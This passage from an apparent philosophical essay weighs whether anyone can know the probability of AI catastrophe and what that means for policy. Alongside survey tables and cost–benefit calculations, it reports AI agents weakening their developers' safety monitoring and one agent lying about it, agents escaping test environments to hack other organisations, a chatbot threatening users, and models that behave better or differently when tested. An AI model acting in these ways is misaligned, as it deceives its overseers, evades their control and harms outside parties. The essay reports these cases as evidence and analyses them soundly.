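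The rule could also exclude too much evidence. A DNA match is statistical evidence too, since it has a small chance of pointing to the wrong person. If jurors must always take that chance seriously, they could never convict on a match alone. If they needn't, a defender of the rule has to explain how the match differs from the evidence about the crowd. Moss could replace the rule with pragmatic encroachment and say that the possibility of an exception matters because a mistake would harm the defendant. That explanation would also apply to the bus company. But wrongly making a spectator pay for a ticket does little harm, so encroachment would protect him least.

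*Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake* (2021) rejects the strategy of using theories of knowledge to settle what courts should do. Courts have practical reasons for their rules of evidence, and it would be a coincidence if those rules closely followed the ordinary concept of knowledge. In the example of the match, a court that relied on crowd statistics would hold people liable whether or not they had paid, so buying a ticket would no longer protect anyone from being sued. That is a good reason to require evidence about the individual spectator, even if the statistics gave the court knowledge that he probably hadn't paid.

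## Whether anyone knows how likely an AI catastrophe is

In the examples so far, the official has heard one figure from one adviser. But if an official asked in late 2026 how likely an AI catastrophe is, the answers would range from zero to 99.99 percent. Some of this spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from people answering different questions.

### The estimates

In the most widely quoted survey, from 2023, AI researchers estimated how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The question set no deadline, so two researchers could agree about the next fifty years and still give different figures.

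In an earlier exercise, a 2022 tournament, AI experts and "superforecasters" spent months trying to persuade each other. Superforecasters are people trained in methods that have worked well for predicting events such as elections and wars. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) calls the tournament the best-executed exercise of its kind up to then.

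The tournament's organisers now run a regular panel of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of a round held in May and June 2026. Panel members estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. They gave separate estimates for a world where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and a world where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

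For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. They gave the highest probability to AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design.

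| Who answered | Event | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | Median 3%; middle half of answers 0.25–12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | Median 0.38%; three quarters at 1% or less |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%; middle 90% of answers 0–70% |
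| Delphi experts, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | Mean 21.5%; 95% confidence interval for the mean 16.9–26.4% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |

The Delphi figure is higher than the others, but it covers a much wider range of events, including a cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody. Saeri and colleagues note that tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030. The 2026 panel's estimates were also lower for higher thresholds. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI will cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, and a 1 to 5 percent chance, depending on progress, that it will kill a tenth of humanity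 by then.

Well-known individuals disagree even more. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists estimates of 99.99 percent from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20 percent from Elon Musk, 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10 to 20 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, gives no figure but thinks "doom" is much less likely than nuclear war. Some of these people mean extinction, and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more.

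People also misstate the period an estimate covers. Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who gave a figure of over 10 percent, was talking about the next decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him correctly but then describes the figure as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030.

An official also has to ask what each estimate assumes about precautions. She needs the probability of catastrophe if she does nothing. Someone may give a low figure because they expect governments to step in, so it would be a mistake to cite that figure as a reason not to. Saeri and colleagues deal with this by asking experts for two estimates. The experts' figure for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 percent to about 12 percent when they assumed that organisations and governments would take cost-effective measures.

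### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of extinction risk from AI are far too unreliable to guide policy. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by citing past frequencies, a well-supported theory or her own record of good forecasts. They think none of these is available here.

Estimating a probability from past frequencies requires a reference class, a set of similar past events. Insurers have one for car accidents, and choosing a different set of drivers might change an estimate by 20 percent. Candidates for AI catastrophe include extinctions of other species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any of these whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal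 adds that extending the trend in deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but that this estimate would cover only the AI that exists now.

This premise seems right. Without a reference class, nobody can get a precise probability from the data. But someone can still know that the probability is above a certain level. For example, an engineer who finds deep cracks in a bridge of a completely new design can know that it is more than 1 percent likely to fail.

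Narayanan and Kapoor support the second premise by comparing AI with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones should occur. We have no such theory for AI. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that people don't even have clear frameworks for thinking about what will happen if AI systems design better AI systems, which then design even better ones.

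Some people have built structured models anyway, estimating the probability of each step towards catastrophe and combining the results. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, gets a best estimate of 1.6 percent this way, but warns that averages mislead when the steps are very uncertain. Suppose catastrophe requires two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 1 percent or 50 percent. The overall risk is then 0.01, 0.5, 0.5 or 25 percent. It is half a percent or less in three cases out of four, but the average is 6.5 percent. An official who maximises expected utility should use the average. She can use the model to see where that figure comes from, but the figure is no more reliable than the guesses she puts in.

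The third premise is that nobody has a relevant record of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so greatly overestimates very rare events. They calculate that showing the first forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

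These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 would be enough under either rule, or roughly a thousand if every question were about an event with a true probability below 1 percent. An extreme overestimate is even easier to detect. If someone correctly gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated events, the chance that none of them happens is only about 5 percent (0.99^300), so if none did, that would be evidence that her estimates were too high. A forecaster could therefore build up a record on rare events. The more serious problem is that success in forecasting floods and coups might not carry over to AI.

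Forecasters are starting to build a track record on AI itself. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts of AI milestones can be tested and are useful. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of experts in a 2025 survey thought it 81 percent likely that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous mathematics problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30 percent. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* states that in the 2022 tournament, experts gave an average probability of 24.6 percent to advances in AI that later happened, and superforecasters gave 9.7 percent. This suggests that the superforecasters underestimated the pace of progress. But this measure leaves out the advances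 that didn't happen, so a person who gave 100 percent to everything would have scored best. And someone can be good at predicting how capable AI will become without being good at predicting whether it will kill people.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside possible biases in the other direction because they think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That rule doesn't help an official estimate the size of the risk, though it may be fair in political debate.

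They also think a government must be able to explain its reasons to the people whose freedom it limits, which is a separate requirement from knowing the risk. An official who had seen confidential test results might know that a risk was at least 10 percent and still be unable to give the public an adequate explanation.

### What misbehaving agents add

More evidence that might change someone's mind about the risk, in either direction, is available now than in 2024, when Narayanan and Kapoor could say there was hardly any. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. It later described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of these agents then falsely denied doing so. Common Dreams mentions reports of agents hacking into outside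 computer systems and deceiving users.

Anyone who has read these reports can know that AI agents sometimes do things their developers never authorised, and that the developers don't always prevent it. This behaviour is a hazard in the ordinary sense, like exposed wiring in a house. It also undermines one common reason for giving a very low estimate, that software only does what people tell it to.

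But these incidents fall far short of a catastrophe. Scribner reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. Hubinger also calls the risk from present models low but worries about later ones. To derive a probability of catastrophe from the incidents, one would have to know how much more capable AI will become, whether the misbehaviour will persist and whether people will correct it in time.

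Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating credences, shows why the same evidence leaves people with different figures. A person's credence in catastrophe after hearing about the incidents, given in the table, depends on her credence beforehand and on how much more likely she thinks such incidents are if the world is heading for catastrophe than if it isn't.

| Credence before | Incidents equally likely either way | Three times as likely | Ten times as likely |
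|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 2% | 5.8% | 16.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 42.9% | 71.4% |

Two people who both choose "three times" still end up with very different estimates if they started at 2 and 20 percent. People also disagree about which column is right. Someone who thinks all new software has embarrassing faults will choose the first. Some forecasters on the 2026 panel expected warning events to prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. On that view, a string of minor incidents could make a catastrophe less likely.

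Alignment tests have similar limits. Researchers put a model in a contrived situation to see whether it will deceive them or resist oversight. A bad result can establish that a particular model sometimes does so, but not how often a much more capable model would do so in ordinary use. A good result may only mean that the model behaves better when it is being tested.

### "About 20 percent"

To apply the conditions for knowledge, we need a definite claim. Suppose the claim is that AI has an "about 20 percent" chance of causing human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment by 2100, where "about 20 percent" means between 15 and 25 percent.

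Disagreement alone doesn't show that nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. A geographer knows that the Earth is round even though some people deny it, partly because she can explain where they went wrong. People who disagree about AI seldom have such an explanation. Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about the risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor report that a follow-up to the tournament traced many disagreements to differences in worldview that go well beyond AI.

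On Hawthorne and Stanley's version of the norm, two people with different estimates can both be right. An AI company employee who has seen unreleased models might have evidence that makes catastrophe 20 percent likely for her, while an outsider's evidence supports only 3 percent. She is probably the best candidate for knowing the figure. But she would still have to weigh her evidence correctly to within five percentage points, and insiders give very different figures.

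It is hard to see how anyone could be that accurate except by luck. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". If the evidence supports 20 percent, Hinton and Musk are about right, but they could easily have said 5 or 40 percent on the same evidence. They would be like the official who drew the right figure from a hat, though their guesses are much better informed.

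Agreement between estimates doesn't help much either, unless people reached them independently. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 AI language models. Their mean answer was 10.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, a far narrower spread than among the researchers. If the models' errors were random and independent, their average would be accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points. But the models probably learned their answers from similar text, which included published surveys. Any error in that text would affect nearly all the models, and averaging would not remove it. Human experts who have all read the same surveys have a milder form of this problem.

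So probably nobody knows that the risk is about 20 percent. The same goes for "about 5 percent" and "about 10 percent", however often surveys and chatbots produce those figures.

### "Between 1 and 50 percent"

A wide range leaves more room for error, and Hinton has defended an even wider one. Fortune quotes him as saying that the chance of AI taking control is very likely more than 1 percent and less than 99 percent, and that nearly all experts agree on this.

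Forecasters disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. In the 2022 tournament, at least a quarter of the AI experts put the probability at 0.25 percent or less, and three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1 percent or less. Losing control of AI is a broader event than extinction, so people who gave these answers might still accept Hinton's lower limit for it. But that breadth also makes the upper limit of 50 percent harder to defend. In New York, Coxon put the probability of losing control above 50 percent on the current path.

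The claim sets both an upper and a lower limit, and a person could know that one is right without knowing that the other is. The upper limit is too low if the pessimists are right that nobody will solve the problem of controlling superintelligent AI in time, and the lower limit is too high if there is a strong but neglected reason to expect that people will always be able to intervene. An official can't rule out either possibility just by choosing a range that includes the estimates of most experts she has heard of. Those estimates aren't a random sample of what the evidence might support, and all of them could be too high or too low.

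The evidence may also be too ambiguous to support this range. If it supports anything from 0.2 to 60 percent, then "between 1 and 50 percent" is too precise and therefore false. I think the lower limit is more secure than the upper one for the event as defined here, which includes permanent disempowerment. But neither is clearly known, and knowing both would not settle a choice with a break-even probability of 10 percent.

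### "Not negligible"

Many warnings give no probability. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, refers to "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Such phrases are vague, which makes them easy to agree with. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a 15 percent probability of doom and called this techno-optimistic, a label they would reserve for a figure about a thousand times lower.

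The claim becomes testable if "not negligible" means at least one in a thousand. An official can support it with several pieces of evidence. Companies are trying to build AI that surpasses people at most tasks, and some believe they are close to automating AI research. Existing AI agents have got round their developers' controls. No one has demonstrated a reliable way of controlling systems much more capable than people. Many of those who know the technology best are alarmed, including some with a financial interest in its success. Because these pieces of evidence don't all depend on each other, the official would still have good grounds if one turned out to be wrong or irrelevant.

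She also has much more room for error than someone who says "about 20 percent". The median expert on the 2026 panel gave 2 percent for a narrower event even assuming slow progress, which is 20 times her threshold. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent for extinction is nearly four times it. The official is right as long as the panel's estimate is too high by less than a factor of 20, or the superforecasters' by less than a factor of nearly four. This isn't guaranteed, because as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, people can overestimate rare events by far more than that.

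Some researchers in the 2023 survey gave a probability of zero, and we can sometimes explain why they disagree with the others. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers recalls arguing that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us all, and now regards this as the kind of first reaction that has well-known replies. He takes the risk seriously but is too uncertain to defend any particular position on it. But not everyone who answers zero relies on this argument, and some may have better ones.

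The most important objection is that failing to rule something out isn't the same as knowing that its probability is at least 0.1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether anyone would believe them if they predicted, without evidence, that aliens were 80 percent likely to land within ten years. The official can't prove that no aliens will land, but she has no reason to think it even 0.1 percent likely. In the case of AI, she has evidence about what companies are doing and how existing systems behave. Nobody can derive 0.1 percent from that evidence, but it plausibly supports a probability at least that high.

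I therefore think a well-informed official can know that the risk isn't negligible in this sense. Someone who believes it only because a headline alarmed her doesn't know it, even though she is right.

Some people make a more useful judgement of the same kind. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* surveyed people who work in national security, and 61 percent thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe was at or above their own threshold for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. They did not need an exact figure to make this decisive claim, but they may not have known it was true, especially if their thresholds were well above 0.1 percent.

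### Confident low estimates

Someone who says the risk is below 0.1 percent is also making a claim about probability and needs grounds for it. She has no better reference class, theory or record of accuracy than the pessimists. The small number of deaths from AI so far supports her only if future systems will be much like present ones. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can justify an estimate of 10 percent, their reasons count just as much against an estimate of 0.01 percent.

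Very low estimates also require great confidence that the pessimists are wrong. Suppose that if their main arguments are sound, catastrophe is 20 percent likely. An official who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the arguments are sound must give catastrophe a probability of at least

0.05 × 0.20 = 1 percent.

To get below 0.1 percent, she would have to be more than 99.5 percent sure that the arguments fail. She might be that sure if she had found a decisive mistake in them, but finding them speculative isn't enough.

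The calculation doesn't determine how seriously to take a story. The official still needs some reason to give the arguments a 5 percent chance of being sound, and she has no such reason for the alien landing. This is the reply to a critic who could object that anyone can use the calculation to make any frightening story look important, as in Pascal's wager.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk of extinction, though they don't offer a low estimate of that risk themselves. A reader of their essay asked how they could be confident of this if the risk is so hard to estimate, since uncertainty is as much a reason to doubt low estimates as high ones. The question is fair because "unnecessary" seems to depend on how large the risk is, although they could have independent reasons for thinking that restrictions backfire.

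Low estimates are easier to defend for short periods and narrow events. The median expert on the 2026 panel put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08 percent if progress is slow and 1 percent if it is rapid. Evidence about what current systems can't do is useful for forecasting the next few months, but much less so for forecasting 2050. If AI improves quickly, such evidence may soon be of little use even for the next few years. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

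## What follows for policy on AI risk

A well-informed official can probably know that the risk of an AI catastrophe isn't negligible, but not that it is about 20 percent. Whether this is enough to act on depends on who has to know it, what a policy would cost and how much it would help.

### Whose knowledge counts

The official in the earlier examples reads the evidence and decides alone. In real governments and companies, advisers study the evidence, someone else decides, and the public sees some of the reasons.

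The knowledge norm applies most directly to the person who decides. She doesn't have to work out the probability herself, because if an adviser knows that the risk is at least 10 percent and she has good grounds to trust him, she can usually learn it from him. But if an equally qualified adviser tells her that the risk is below 1 percent, and she can't tell which of them is right, she doesn't know, even if one of them does. Letting her act on the first adviser's knowledge would help little, because she can't tell that he is the one who has it.

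Members of a legislature may vote for the same bill for different reasons, such as fear of biological weapons or of losing control of AI. There may then be no single probability claim that the legislature acts on, though the knowledge norm can still apply to each member's vote.

Officials often know more than the public record contains. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large companies that build the most capable AI models to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law exempts these summaries, and reports of serious incidents, from public records requests. An official who reads them could know something about a model that no voter can check. She could then satisfy the knowledge norm without meeting Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that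 a government explain its reasons to the people it restricts.

### Three policies and their costs

Suppose again that a catastrophe would cause a loss of L = 100 units. A policy that costs C and removes a fraction r of the risk has a break-even probability of C / (r × L). The costs and effects in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

| Policy | Cost, C | Fraction of the risk removed, r | Break-even probability |
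|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rule | 0.1 | 0.02 | 5% |
| Release delay | 1 | 0.05 | 20% |
| Long pause, if costly and half effective | 20 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Long pause, if cheaper and more effective | 10 | 0.9 | About 11% |

An official who knows only that the risk is at least 10 percent knows enough to order the disclosure rule, but not the delay or either pause. Two officials who agree that the risk is 25 percent should still disagree about the pause if one accepts the third row and the other accepts the fourth.

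Such disagreements are likely. A pause would delay or prevent new medicines and other benefits. Its effect depends on whether every leading developer complies and whether researchers use the time well. If careful developers stopped and careless ones overtook them, the pause could increase the risk, in which case no probability of catastrophe would justify it.

So the official needs to know more than p, the probability of catastrophe without the policy. She needs to know whether p × r is greater than C / L, which is 1 percent for the release delay. Suppose she knows that p is between 10 and 30 percent and that r is between 3 and 10 percent. Then p × r could be anything from 0.3 to 3 percent. Even if she learned that p was exactly 20 percent, p × r could be anything from 0.6 to 2 percent, and she still wouldn't know whether to order the delay.

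Cheap measures are much easier to justify. Suppose 100 units are worth $1,000 trillion, which is less than ten years of world output and probably too low a price for human extinction. The disclosure rule in the table would then cost $1 trillion, far more than some extra paperwork at a few companies. If it cost $10 billion over the rest of the century, C would be 0.001 and the break-even probability would be

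0.001 / (0.02 × 100) = 0.05 percent.

An official who knows that the risk is at least 0.1 percent would then know enough about the risk. At this price, she would still need to know that the rule would remove at least 1 percent of that risk.

### Should scientists allow for the cost of error?

Officials get most of their information about risk from scientists. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists must themselves consider how bad a mistake would be. No hypothesis is completely certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and the more serious the error would be, the stronger the evidence has to be. For example, she should want more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

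Suppose an evaluator must label an AI model either "safe" or "unsafe". If missing a dangerous model is 19 times as bad as raising a false alarm, she should say "unsafe" whenever the probability of danger is above 5 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. Her label therefore depends on a value judgement that the official may not share.

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists' task is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, and that they needn't accept or reject them. This would suit people who use the same result for different purposes. A school choosing a tutoring program and a laboratory deciding whether to give an AI agent access to its servers could both start from "3 percent" and apply their own thresholds.

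Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is 3 percent must accept the claim that it is 3 percent, and she could be wrong about that too. A Bayesian would answer, as in the case of Elvis, that having a credence doesn't require a belief about a probability. This is a good answer for someone making up her own mind, but it works less well for an adviser, who tells other people what the evidence supports.

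The philosopher Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument. *Inductive Risk* describes her view that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error and set burdens of proof accordingly. Such choices often come up before anyone calculates a probability. For example, an evaluator has to decide whether an agent that interpreted its instructions loosely was deceptive. If 10 transcripts in 1,000 are clearly deceptive and another 10 are borderline, she could report a rate of 1 or 2 percent. It would be better to report both and explain the difference.

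Isaac Levi objected that Rudner's argument confuses deciding what to believe with deciding what to do, and that only the second requires value judgements. This distinction is useful for advisers. High stakes give them a reason to run more tests and describe borderline cases fully, but not to raise an estimate from 10 to 20 percent. The official already weighs the size of the loss when deciding what to do, so raising the estimate would count the loss twice.

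### How much evidence precaution requires

Under precautionary principles, governments should act against some threats before anyone has proved that harm will follow. Governments adopted a well-known version at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under that version, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out certainty as the threshold but doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

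A bare possibility of harm can't be enough to justify a precaution, because precautions can cause disasters too. A long AI pause might delay a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic. It is more reasonable to require the official to know that the risk is above the measure's break-even probability. She would then need less evidence of danger for measures with small downsides than for measures with large ones. The phrase "cost-effective" already suggests such a threshold, since nobody can tell whether a measure is cost-effective without some idea of its cost and its effect.

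Laws on AI state their risk thresholds in words. Under *Article 90* of the EU's AI Act, a panel of scientists may alert the authorities when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete risk. California's SB 53 covers any "foreseeable and material risk" of a catastrophe. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, New York's proposed RAISE Act was narrower, requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions. "Probable" suggests more than 50 percent, while a 2 percent risk could well be foreseeable and material. But without a number in the law, two officials can agree that a risk is 2 percent and disagree about whether the law covers it.

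### The dispute over evidence-based policy

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that "highly committal" policies should require a high standard of evidence about the risks. They also called for research on how much AI adds to existing risks. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, made a similar argument in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53. He said the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence.

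Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that evidence is indispensable but argue that setting the standard of evidence too high makes evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Some harms are harder to measure than others, and companies that would be affected by regulation fund or carry out much of the research.

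A good record can also mislead. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 10 percent chance of disaster on each flight would still have a 39 percent chance (0.9^9) of completing its first nine.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's long campaign to delay regulation, and complain that five of Bommasani's co-authors had business affiliations that the article didn't list. (The article later included a general notice that some authors had unlisted affiliations.) These affiliations are a reason to check the article's claims carefully, but its argument could be sound whoever made it.

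Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to separate two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, for example by banning a type of model. Process regulation limits how they work, for example by making them register models or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. They list 15 process measures. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine, while the United States and Britain had each adopted one.

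The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. Bommasani's standard applies to highly committal policies, which most process rules are not. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani, Singer and colleagues later set out the approach behind SB 53, which *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma by generating evidence. The two sides still disagree about expensive measures such as a long pause. Casper and colleagues call the costs of registration "practically negligible" compared with the risks, which is plausible for registration but less obvious for all 15 measures together.

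### Who should have to prove what

People on both sides of the argument about expensive measures appeal to high stakes.

Opponents of a pause can argue that it would deprive people of better medicine and science, limit what they may build, and perhaps let less careful developers take the lead. A government should have more than speculation to justify imposing such burdens on millions of people. Regulations are also hard to repeal once officials and companies have adapted to them.

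Supporters of stricter rules can argue that extinction is irreversible. Developers profit from releasing a model, while people who never agreed to the risk bear much of it. Developers also have the models, test results and incident logs, so they can provide evidence of safety more easily than anyone else can provide evidence of danger. Makers of aircraft and nuclear reactors already have to show that their products are safe. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, accepts part of this argument. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing the most advanced training runs.

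Taken to extremes, requiring proof of safety or proof of danger decides the policy in advance. Suppose a developer had to show that a model causes a serious incident in fewer than one in 1,000 uses. To be 95 percent confident of this, it would need about 3,000 independent trials without an incident, since 0.999^3,000 is about 5 percent. Even that might not be enough, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues. OpenAI calls rigorous safety cases "aspirational". If no developer can meet the standard, requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban. Requiring proof that a catastrophe is likely could similarly rule out every restriction until it is too late to prevent one.

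Pragmatic encroachment doesn't determine which side should have to provide the evidence. If high stakes make a probability harder to know, they could make it harder for the official to know that the risk is high enough for a pause, and for a developer to know that it is low enough to continue. The effect should be greater for the side whose mistake would do more harm. The table uses the same illustrative figures as before to show how much harm each mistake would do on average.

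| Policy | Net loss from adopting it if the risk is 1% | Net gain missed by refusing it if the risk is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rule | 0.08 | 0.9 |
| Release delay | 0.95 | 1.5 |
| Costly, half-effective pause | 19.5 | 5 |
| Cheaper, more effective pause | 9.1 | 35 |

If the pause is costly and half effective, pausing by mistake is the worse error, so encroachment would mainly make it harder to know that the risk is above 40 percent. If the pause is cheaper and more effective, refusing it by mistake is worse, so encroachment would mainly make it harder to know that the risk is below 11 percent. Which side has the harder task therefore depends on the pause's cost and effectiveness, which the two sides disagree about.

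Even if encroachment left both sides without knowledge, someone would still have to choose. An official who wanted to minimise her maximum regret over this range, for example, would adopt everything except the costly pause. A burden of proof determines what happens when nobody knows enough. The best reasons for placing it on either side are practical, such as who can get the evidence, who bears the harm and which mistake people could undo. These reasons might support dividing the burden, so that a developer must show that a particular model's safeguards work and a government must show that stopping all development would do more good than harm.

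### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million.

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a provider to reduce a risk when an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU. The Commission may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The clause on withdrawal has no evidence threshold of its own, although every request must be "necessary and appropriate". This is surprising, because withdrawing a widely used model would usually cost more than adding a safeguard, and so should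 require stronger evidence.

The Commission has not used these stronger powers against OpenAI or Anthropic. In 2026 both companies disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other organisations, including the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October, which Euronews called the rules' first enforcement test (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month or in January. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act, which exempts research, covers these incidents.

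None of this has required the Commission to know how likely a catastrophe is. It could ask for information merely because the incidents had happened. To fine a company, it would have to establish that the company broke a rule. A probability claim would matter if the Commission ordered safeguards or a withdrawal because of systemic risk, and a withdrawal might require quite a strong claim.

### California's SB 53

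SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, resembles the disclosure rule in the calculation. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, in one of several listed ways. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on the same subject.

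California's lawmakers gave no probability in SB 53. The law's findings mention "concern" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks, which seems enough for a measure that mainly requires paperwork, provided the paperwork does some good. The events the law covers are also much smaller than human extinction, and the 2026 expert panel thought an incident killing 50 people or costing $100 billion was more likely than not by 2050. To justify the law, lawmakers needed to know only that such incidents were a real possibility and that better information would help people prevent some of them.

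SB 53 doesn't hold companies to a standard of knowledge either. It prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk but makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that wrongly told the public that its model posed little risk would not have broken this rule if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The rule is closer to a norm of justified belief than to a knowledge norm.

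The reporting rule has already missed important evidence. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that, according to the state, the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents didn't meet the law's threshold. Most kinds of critical incident in the law involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophe. (The exception is a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.)

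This is a poor way to learn about rare disasters. Suppose that one escape in 1,000 would cause serious harm. A regulator who heard only about harmful escapes would probably hear nothing during the first few hundred, while one who heard about every escape could see whether escapes were becoming more common. Singer and colleagues argue that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

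### OpenAI's shelved model

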